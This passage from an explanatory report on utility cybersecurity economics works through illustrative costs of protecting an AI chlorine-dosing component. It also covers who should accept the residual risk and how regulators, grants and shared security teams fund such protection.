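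Industrial equipment often does not meet that condition. Suppose a relay and valve cost $60,000 a year and would remove almost all of the $120,000 expected loss. The utility should buy them, even though they cost half the expected loss, because buying only part of the equipment would give no protection. The 37% limit is therefore a useful warning against a plan that costs $100,000 a year in staff time and software, but a poor reason to reject one well-chosen piece of hardware.

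### Counting the customers' losses

The $4 million includes only what the utility would lose. If unsafe water closed businesses, made people ill and forced households to buy bottled water, customers might lose another $30 million, or $500 each. The total consequence would then be $34 million.

| Attempts a year | Expected loss to the utility | 37% of it | Expected loss including customers | 37% of it |
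|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $12,000 | $4,400 | $102,000 | $37,500 |
| 0.1 | $120,000 | $44,000 | $1,020,000 | $375,000 |
| 0.5 | $600,000 | $221,000 | $5,100,000 | $1,876,000 |

At 0.1 attempts a year, the ceiling rises from $44,000 to $375,000, or about $6 for each person served. The best amount to spend rises much less. If $44,000 still removes 63% of the remaining risk, the formula gives about $139,000. More protection is worth buying until the remaining expected loss, which now includes customers' losses, falls to $44,000 a year.

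A water utility has more reason than a private company to count its customers' losses, even if it will never have to pay for them, because its customers can't switch to another supplier and often own the utility through their town. A J100 assessment reports the community's losses beside the utility's own, so that whoever decides can see both. However, the customers would also pay for the protection, and some might prefer a lower bill to a smaller risk. The utility should do the calculation with and without its customers' losses and tell its board which figures it used.

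### Can anyone know the likelihood of a deliberate attack?

Some engineers reject this calculation because they doubt that a utility can estimate the likelihood of an attack. Pipes break at a fairly stable rate, but attackers choose when to act, and their choices depend on politics, money and what worked last time. In April 2026, EPA (2026) and other agencies warned that attackers affiliated with Iran were already disrupting OT at some water systems. A likelihood estimate based on earlier years would have been wrong by July. These engineers think a utility should instead start with the worst consequences and make each one physically impossible or much milder, as in Idaho National Laboratory's consequence-driven method.

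EPA's current default partly adopts this position. It sets threat likelihood to 1.0, which reduces the formula to consequence × vulnerability, so the utility no longer has to guess how often attackers will try. The 2010 edition of J100 also included a substitute indicator for terrorist attacks, because its designers knew that few utilities could estimate the real likelihood.

A utility that ignores likelihood has no basis for deciding when to stop spending. Staff at any waterworks can imagine an event that poisons the town. If all such events are treated as certain, almost any measure against them looks worthwhile, and a utility with two technical employees has no way to choose between a better relay and a higher fence. People who refuse to estimate likelihood also tend to do it implicitly, by leaving out events they consider far-fetched.

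A calculation that runs backwards avoids part of the dispute. The utility can ask how frequent attempts would have to be for a measure to pay for itself. A measure that costs $8,000 a year and stops 60% of otherwise successful attacks breaks even at

$8,000 / (0.6 × 0.3 × $4,000,000) ≈ 0.011 attempts a year

The break-even point is therefore one attempt in 90 years. People who disagree about whether the right figure is 0.05 or 0.5 attempts a year can agree that it is higher than this, so the utility can buy the measure without settling the argument. If the break-even point had been 0.2 attempts a year, the disagreement would matter, and the utility would have to say openly that it was making a bet.

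The consequence-first approach is therefore better for finding events that need an engineering solution, and the formula is better for choosing between ordinary measures with different prices. The utility needs both for B, because nobody has useful data on attacks against dosing models and the measures that could protect B differ in cost by more than a factor of three.

### Ranking three countermeasures for component B

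The utility compares the limiter and fallback in the dosing PLC, the independent analyser with its relay and outlet valve, and a learned detector that monitors B's readings and doses for signs of manipulation. All prices and percentages are invented. The utility spreads the purchase price over ten years for the conventional equipment and five for the detector, since models become outdated sooner.

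| Countermeasure | Purchase, per year | Retesting, per year | Monitoring, per year | Total | Risk removed if used alone | Cost per $1 of risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limiter and fallback | $3,000 | $3,000 | $2,000 | $8,000 | 60%, or $72,000 | $0.11 |
| Independent analyser and relay | $10,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 | $18,000 | 70%, or $84,000 | $0.21 |
| Learned detector | $8,000 | $12,000 | $8,000 | $28,000 | 20%, or $24,000 | $1.17 |

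The detector costs more than the risk it removes, and most of its cost comes after the purchase. Someone has to retest it whenever the plant or the model changes. At the 0.1% false-positive rate considered for component A, operators would also spend about 131 hours a year on false alarms. The detector would have ranked ahead of the relay on purchase price alone ($40,000 against $100,000).

The percentages in the table can't be added together, because two measures may stop the same attack. The limiter leaves $48,000 of expected loss. If the relay stops 70% of the attacks that get past the limiter, it removes another $33,600 at a cost of $18,000, or $0.54 per dollar of loss removed. The relay is still worth buying, although it is much less cost-effective than it looked in the table. The detector would then cost $28,000 and remove 20% of the remaining $14,400, or $2,880, so the utility should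 stop after the relay. It would spend $26,000 a year on protection, well below the Gordon–Loeb ceiling.

The 70% estimate assumes that the limiter and the relay fail independently. This assumption is plausible because the relay does not use the plant's network, but it would be wrong if one technician maintained both and made the same mistake on each.

The utility also has to compare these options with not installing B. Suppose B saves $80,000 a year and costs $30,000 a year for its licence, retraining, tests of each new version and checks for drift. That leaves $50,000 a year before security costs.

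| Choice | Countermeasures | Remaining risk to the utility | Net gain, utility's losses only | Net gain, including customers' losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not install B | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| B with no added protection | $0 | $120,000 | −$70,000 | −$970,000 |
| B with the limiter | $8,000 | $48,000 | −$6,000 | −$366,000 |
| B with the limiter and relay | $26,000 | $14,400 | $9,600 | −$98,400 |
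| B with all three | $54,000 | $11,520 | −$15,520 | −$101,920 |

The table counts only the risk that B adds. Without B, an attacker could still change the dose through the SCADA server. The relay would help against that attack too, so a utility that would want it even without B should not attribute its full cost to B.

If the utility counts only its own losses, B with the limiter and relay is worth $9,600 a year, and a single bad week of retraining could cost that much. If it also counts its customers' losses, B is not worth installing at 0.1 attempts a year. B would break even at about 0.02 attempts a year, or one in 50 years, but nobody can show that attempts are that rare.

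The result is also sensitive to how well the relay works. If it stopped 95% of the attacks that got past the limiter instead of 70%, the remaining risk would fall to $2,400 for the utility and $20,400 with customers included, and B would gain about $3,600 a year even on the wider count. Staff can easily test a relay with a high-chlorine sample, but they can't test how likely an attack is. The utility should therefore find out how often the relay and the valve fail before debating likelihood further.

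The $80,000 saving is also uncertain, because it is a projection for a Los Angeles County wastewater plant, and a smaller plant may save less. If B saved $60,000, it would lose money in every row of the table. A conventional controller that follows flow and measured chlorine might achieve half the saving without B's yearly tests, and would then probably be the better purchase.

### Who accepts the remaining risk

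EPA's 2021 guidance lists four ways to deal with a risk: control it, transfer it, avoid it or accept it. The limiter controls the risk, and not installing B avoids it. Insurance transfers some of the cost, but the health risk stays with the customers. Whenever B is running, someone at the utility is accepting the residual risk, even if nobody has documented it.

The engineer who estimates the risk should not be the one who accepts it, because the engineer may want the project to go ahead and doesn't control the budget. The supplier can't accept it either, since the supplier doesn't answer to the town. Someone with the authority to pay for more protection or switch B off should decide. A plant manager could reasonably accept the risk of a wasted month of chlorine. An event that could cost the utility $4 million and its customers $30 million should go to the board or the town council, even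 if the expected loss after countermeasures is only $14,400 a year.

A written acceptance should be specific enough for a later reader to see when it no longer applies. For B, it would state the event, the range of estimates, the countermeasures they rely on, whether they include customers' losses, and the date the acceptance ends. The board would have to decide again if B gained a new permission, if the relay failed a test, or if attackers damaged another utility through a similar component. The last condition is important when a supplier's model runs at many plants. The FBI and EPA warned in July that similar network setups, installed by the same outside firms, might let attackers who succeed against one customer do the same to others.

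Outsiders will rarely check the decision, because a US water utility does not submit its risk assessment to the government (EPA, 2024). The utility also cannot publish the full assessment, because an attacker could use it. In the example, customers would bear $30 million of a $34 million loss and might never learn that anyone had accepted the risk for them. The board could publish a summary that gives the size of the possible loss and the yearly cost of reducing it, without describing the weaknesses.

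Power companies have less freedom to accept risk. When FERC approved the first CIP standards in 2008, it ordered NERC to remove wording that would have let a company accept a risk instead of meeting a requirement. On an interconnected grid, a risk that one company accepts also affects its neighbours. The grid operator can still decide how much error to tolerate in its load forecast, but if the forecasting server meets the CIP definition, managers cannot waive the requirements that apply to it.

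## Who pays for countermeasures

The limiter, the independent analyser and the relay would cost the hypothetical utility $26,000 a year. Its board could agree with the whole risk calculation and still refuse to spend the money, because other people would bear most of the loss from an attack.

### Why a utility may spend too little

The utility would bear only about 12% of the loss from an attack through component B, and its customers would bear the rest. Counting the customers' losses raised the best amount to spend on countermeasures from about $44,000 to $139,000 a year. A utility that judges the risk correctly but counts only its own losses could therefore underspend by about $95,000 a year.

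Other attacks hurt the utility more directly. In October 2024, a cyber incident forced American Water, which serves more than 14 million customers, to disconnect its billing system and online portals, according to the Cyber Readiness Institute's *Water Utilities Need Cyber Support*. A company that cannot send bills loses income, so it has a good reason to protect its billing computers, perhaps better than it protects its dosing pumps.

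When one utility pays for protection, other utilities also benefit. If it pays to find a fault in a dosing model, all the supplier's other customers gain when the supplier fixes it. Each customer therefore has a reason to wait for another to pay for the test.

Spending on security also competes with spending on pipe repairs. At the prices Suffolk County pays, $26,000 would repair three or four broken mains. Residents complain to the council when a main floods their street, but nobody notices when the relay stops an attack.

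### How regulated prices treat equipment and testing

State regulators set the prices of most investor-owned utilities in the United States. Leaving out taxes, the usual formula is

allowed revenue = operating costs + depreciation + (rate of return × rate base)

The rate base is the value of the company's equipment that customers have not yet paid off. Suppose a company buys a $100,000 relay and analyser that will last ten years, and the regulator allows an 8% return. In the first year, the company collects $10,000 for depreciation and $8,000 as a return, for a total of $18,000. If it spends $18,000 on retesting a model instead, it collects the same amount but earns no return.

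The economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed in 1962 that this kind of regulation can lead a company to use too much capital. For component B, the bias favours the relay, which is a good countermeasure anyway and needs little more than a periodic test. But the bias also gives the company a reason to buy an AI component and then neglect it, since most of B's costs recur every year.

Prices usually stay fixed between reviews, which can be several years apart. If a company starts spending $20,000 a year on tests just after a review and the next one is three years away, its shareholders pay the $60,000. A company that skips tests whose cost is already included in its prices keeps the money.

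Publicly owned utilities have no shareholders, and a council or board often sets their prices. These utilities can still favour equipment over testing, because a town can borrow to buy a relay and spread the cost over ten years, but it normally has to pay for testing out of the current year's water bills.

### Five-year price reviews in England and Wales

Ofwat, the water regulator for England and Wales, has tried to remove the bias towards equipment. Every five years, companies submit plans and Ofwat reviews prices, setting each company an allowance for total expenditure that covers both equipment and running costs. The current period runs from 2025 to 2030. The company recovers part of the allowance from customers straight away. The rest is added to its regulatory capital value, on which it earns a return. Because this split does not depend on whether the company buys a relay or pays for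 testing, neither choice earns it more.

Ofwat can also fund specific improvements on the condition that customers get the money back if the company does not deliver them. A US regulator could do the same for AI by allowing a company $20,000 a year for retesting and reclaiming the money if there is no test report.

The five-year period suits planning for pipes better than planning for software. A company that did not foresee a dosing model when it wrote its plan may have to fund testing it from its existing allowance until 2030. The company also keeps a share of any underspending, so it can still gain by skipping a test that has no condition attached. The UK government announced in 2025 that it would replace Ofwat with a new regulator, which could change these rules.

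### FERC's incentive for power companies

Congress asked FERC in 2021 to reward power companies for voluntary security spending, and FERC responded with Order 893 in April 2023. According to FERC's *Cybersecurity Incentives*, a company can treat an eligible expense as if it were equipment, recovering it over up to five years and earning a return on the balance. The spending must materially improve security, and no law or reliability standard may already require it. The incentive ends if the measure becomes mandatory, so a company that complies early with a new CIP standard earns the return only until the deadline.

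By September 2024, not one company had applied, according to Morgan Lewis' *Why Haven’t FERC Cybersecurity Incentives Incentivized Cybersecurity Investments by Electric Utilities?* (2024). An example with illustrative figures shows why. A company spends $2 million on network monitoring and recovers $400,000 of it each year. The balances at the start of the five years are $2 million, $1.6 million, $1.2 million, $0.8 million and $0.4 million. They add up to $6 million, so a 10% return brings in $600,000. But the company has to finance those balances. If financing costs 8%, its real gain is

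$6,000,000 × (0.10 − 0.08) = $120,000

That is $24,000 a year before legal fees. Morgan Lewis warns that the fees could exceed the benefit if another party contests the application. FERC had proposed adding two percentage points to the return, which would have doubled the gain in this example if shareholders financed the whole balance. FERC dropped the addition from the final rule, the American Public Power Association reported. Commissioner James Danly dissented, arguing that the rule did not follow Congress's instruction to encourage investment.

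Only two kinds of spending are presumed to qualify for FERC's incentive: joining a federal programme that shares information about threats, and monitoring a company's internal network. A company that wanted the incentive for testing an AI component would have to prove to FERC that the testing qualifies. Companies that sell power at market prices would also have to file a separate cost-based rate. Grid operators rely on the load forecast, but many are non-profits, so the chance to earn a return would be of little use to them.

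### Loans and grants

Water utilities cannot use Order 893. Their main federal source is a pair of state revolving funds, one for drinking water and one for wastewater. Congress gives money to the states, the states lend it to utilities at low interest, and the repayments finance new loans. The loans can pay for security equipment but not for routine operation. States may also set aside up to 31% of their drinking water grants for other purposes, including technical help for small systems. This set-aside money is more likely than a loan to pay for testing a model.

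Congress provided $1.126 billion for the drinking water fund and $1.639 billion for the wastewater fund in the 2026 financial year, according to AMWA, an association of large public water utilities. A House committee's bill for 2027 would cut these amounts to $910 million and $1.192 billion, about 24% less in total. The president asked for cuts that would effectively eliminate both funds, according to CASA's *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY2027 EPA Spending Bill*. The 2027 amounts were still unsettled in mid-November, when Neenan (2026) reported in *Senate GOP Appropriators Would Provide $40 Million for ReConnect in 2027* that government funding would run out on 11 December.

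States control only part of this money. Congress assigned $1.6 billion of the roughly $2.8 billion for 2026 to 1,163 named projects, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats. Those projects average $1.4 million each, so a $30,000 limiter is unlikely to be chosen as one. The House committee's bill also includes $2.25 million for resilience grants to drinking water systems that serve 10,000 people or more. Divided equally among all systems of that size, the money would come to roughly $500 each.

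The State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program gave money to states, which had to direct 80% of it to local government services. Reports of its legal status conflict. Quinlan (2026), in *Restoring State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program tops NASCIO’s congressional priorities*, reports that the programme expired in September 2025 and that Congress had not renewed it a year later. MeriTalk's *State Tech Officials Urge Congress To Renew Cybersecurity Grants* reports that Congress reauthorised it in 2026 but gave it no funding. On either account, the programme has no new money. State and local associations have asked for $300 million for one year, which Quinlan describes as roughly the programme's past average.

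Small power utilities have their own programme, which serves rural cooperatives, municipal utilities and small investor-owned companies. In 2021, Congress provided $250 million for it over five years. The U.S. Department of Energy announced a prize competition worth nearly $9 million, then opened a $70 million funding round in November 2023. More recently, the American Public Power Association received $2 million to help its members respond to incidents. *H.R. 7266* (2026) would authorise another $250 million, and a committee sent it to the full U.S. House of Representatives in April 2026. Even if the bill becomes law, Congress would have to provide the money separately.

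### Free assessments and Project Watershed 250

EPA offers water utilities free cybersecurity assessments, and CISA will scan a utility's internet-facing equipment at no charge. The number of utilities CISA can help in person depends on its staffing. Representative Delia Ramirez said at a hearing in May that about 1,100 of the agency's positions were vacant. CISA's October 2026 strategy gives priority to infrastructure whose disruption would most affect public health, the economy or national security, which may leave small towns waiting.

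Project Watershed 250, launched in San Antonio on 31 August 2026, involves thirteen private companies, including Microsoft, Google, Palo Alto Networks and Dragos, according to Axios' *Trump administration launches new program to secure water systems* (2026). EPA and CISA are the federal partners, and Texas Cyber Command, a state agency, oversees the work. Texas created the agency in 2025 with $135 million, according to Route Fifty's *White House launches water cybersecurity pilot in Texas* (2026), so the federal government chose a state that had already paid for much of the organisation the project needs.

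Participating utilities receive assessments and hands-on help with repairs, according to Texas Cyber Command's *Texas to lead “Project Watershed 250” cybersecurity pilot*. eSecurity Planet's *Project Watershed 250* (2026) also lists AI tools and red-teaming. The launch statement does not specify how many utilities will take part. Texas has more than 7,400 public water systems, so even 200 participants would be only about 3% of the total.

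Axios describes the project as a six-month pilot, which would end around February 2027, but National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross called it a 60-day pilot in September and said his office would extend the approach to other sectors, according to MeriTalk's *ONCD Plans to Expand Project Watershed 250 to Other Sectors*. In late October, MeriTalk (2026) described the help on offer but gave no results. A useful measure would be the number of PLCs reachable over the internet before the project, after it, and a year after the free help ends.

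Even if a company donated the learned detector that the invented utility rejected, retesting and monitoring it would cost the utility $20,000 a year. That is about $17,000 more than the detector would save the utility in losses. If the utility also counted its customers' losses, the detector would remove about $24,500 of expected loss and be just worth keeping. The utility should ask what a donated tool will cost each year before accepting it.

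### What small utilities can afford

Cost per customer is a bigger problem for a small waterworks than for a city utility. If a full-time security specialist costs $150,000 a year, a utility serving 60,000 people would pay $2.50 per person. Braham, with fewer than 2,000 residents, would pay more than $75 per resident.

It is harder to tell how many eligible utilities use the available help, because the published figures give a programme's reach but not the share of utilities that joined. Tennessee's chief information officer told Congress that federal grants had helped to secure nearly 90,000 computers and other devices on local government networks, but she did not say how many belonged to waterworks. The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which the federal government has partly stopped funding, provided free services to 18,000 organisations, according to Quinlan,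 but these included schools, hospitals and police forces.

If few utilities take up the grants, the reason may be a lack of staff time rather than carelessness. Someone has to apply for the money, give the assessors access and make the repairs, and in a small town the same person may also run the treatment plant.

### Should a mandate come with money?

Many local officials object to unfunded mandates, which are duties that a higher level of government imposes without paying for them. At the May hearing, Colin Ahern, New York's director of security and intelligence, said the federal government expects states to manage threats from foreign powers while it withdraws its own support. A town cannot control whether a foreign government attacks it, so there is a fair case for national taxpayers to share the cost.

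Utilities already charge customers for making water safe, including chlorination, which is an argument for funding security the same way. Grants can reward utilities that delayed basic work, and they can stop while the costs continue. Customers could reasonably pay for ordinary controls such as separate passwords, with public money going to places where the cost per person is too high.

In March 2026, New York became the first state with detailed baseline cybersecurity rules for water systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Cyber Grants for States Are Authorized but Unfunded, Officials Say* (2026). The rules vary with the size of the system, and the state also provides a grant fund and a technical assistance team of full-time civil servants. Small systems may get more from the team than from the grants, since a town that receives $50,000 still has to find someone who can use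 it well.

### Sharing a security team

If 30 towns the size of Braham shared one specialist, the cost would fall from $75 to $2.50 per person. A shared team can also compare plants and notice the same attack at several of them. Philip Stupak, a former White House cyber official, supports such arrangements and points to Texas Cyber Command's regional centres, where university students gain experience by helping organisations that lack security staff. The Texas Water Development Board's *Cybersecurity Resources* also lists a managed security service run by the state.

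The main danger is that a team with remote access to 30 plants gives an attacker one route into all of them. The towns can reduce this risk by sending the team copies of their data through one-way links and letting it connect to a plant only when an operator switches the connection on. Students and outside analysts may not know a plant's process well, so a local operator still has to decide whether a strange chlorine reading is an attack or a dirty sensor.

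Shared services need steady funding too. State and local governments can use the federal cybersecurity grants to pay for MS-ISAC membership, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services*. Because the grant programme has no new money, they may soon have to pay for membership themselves.

A shared team could maintain a simulator and a secret collection of test attacks for AI components, and employ people who know how to use them. It could test a supplier's standard model once for all 30 towns. Each town would still need some tests of its own if the supplier tuned the model to local water, but it would not have to invent the methods.

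### Charging data centres

Participants at a security conference in October 2026 suggested that data-centre companies help pay for the security of the water systems that cool their equipment. Stupak argued that an attacker could disrupt a data centre by targeting the small utility that supplies it. If so, the data centre makes the utility a more attractive target and creates a security cost that the utility's other customers would not otherwise have.

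Utilities commonly base each customer group's prices on the cost of serving that group, and the same rule could limit this charge. Suppose the invented utility needs Level 2 protection for its residents, but would need Level 3 if a data centre arrived, which would cost an extra $100,000 a year. The data centre should pay the extra $100,000, while all customers share the cost of Level 2.

Charges based on the harm from each customer's loss of water would be less fair, because hospitals would pay a great deal. Many of the customers whose loss of water would matter most have less money than a data-centre company. Corman (2026), who testified to a House committee in May, runs a project on protecting these customers.

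A large contributor may also want influence over the utility's decisions. A data centre needs a constant flow of cooling water, but the utility sometimes has to stop the flow to protect residents from unsafe water. The contract should leave that decision to the utility. It should also cover the full life of any equipment the utility buys for the data centre, so that residents don't have to pay the remaining cost if the company leaves early.

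### Money for buying AI and money for testing it

None of the programmes described above appears to set money aside for testing the AI components that utilities already run, although a smaller or newer programme may. Watershed supplies AI tools to find weaknesses in water systems. Its red-teaming could include a dosing model, but its published aims do not mention this.

The Department of Energy's Project Armor pays for assessments and security upgrades at energy sites over five years, according to MeriTalk's *DOE, Laboratories Turning to AI to Secure Electric Grid* (2026). These assessments could include examining an AI model. The same article describes an AI model of the grid that national laboratories are building, which researchers say calculates 4,000 times faster than most utilities can. A utility that adopts this model will need to check it, and faster calculations do not reduce the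 cost of that check.

Suppliers of control equipment also need help to find flaws in their products. Corman told the committee that Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to a powerful AI model, had included no industrial control system vendors. Utilities cannot make up for this because they seldom have their suppliers' source code.

Grants for training may be the closest substitute, and an employee who learns to test a model can repeat the test after the grant ends. In December 2026, Maryland announced a $1.1 million programme to teach cybersecurity to workers in water, energy and other sectors, with awards of up to $550,000 over two years, according to WGMD's *Governor Moore and Maryland Department of Labor Announce Grant Program* (2026).

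Existing grant programmes that pay for AI components could require utilities to budget for five years of testing and could contribute to that cost. Fewer utilities would receive a model, but those that did could afford to test it.

### A budget for the invented utility

All prices in the budget below are illustrative, and those for B, the limiter and the relay are the same as earlier. The vulnerability assessment takes place every 15 months, so it appears four times in five years.

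| Item | Year one | Five years | Likely source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limiter and fallback | $35,000 | $55,000 | Loan for equipment; water bills for the rest |
| Independent analyser and relay | $108,000 | $140,000 | Loan for equipment; water bills for the rest |
| Separate control network and one-way link for A and C | $44,000 | $60,000 | Loan for equipment; water bills for the rest |
| B's licence, retraining, tests and drift checks | $30,000 | $150,000 | Water bills |
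| Tests of A and C | $10,000 | $50,000 | Water bills |
| Log reviews and checks for exposed equipment | $12,000 | $60,000 | Water bills, partly replaced by free scans |
| Vulnerability assessment | $15,000 | $60,000 | Water bills or a free assessment |
| Practice in running the plant by hand | $6,000 | $30,000 | Water bills |
| Total | $260,000 | $605,000 | |

Equipment costs $170,000, which is 65% of first-year spending but only 28% of the five-year total. If a grant covered all the equipment, the utility would still have to pay the remaining $435,000 over five years.

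A subsidised loan would help little. If the utility borrowed $170,000 for ten years at 2% interest, it would repay about $18,900 a year, compared with $22,000 at 5%. Paperwork costs could cancel out the $3,100 saving, so the utility should apply for such a loan mainly as part of a larger project, such as a new pumping station.

With the 2% loan, the budget averages about $106,000 a year, which is 0.5% of revenue, or $1.77 per person served. If B achieves its projected saving of $80,000, that would cover about three-quarters of the budget. About a third of the five-year budget would be worth spending even without B, since the control network, the log reviews, the assessments and the manual practice also protect against ordinary attacks.

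The board should approve the yearly costs together with the equipment. If it later cuts the money for testing B, the operators should return the plant to its fixed setpoints, which need no licence or retraining.
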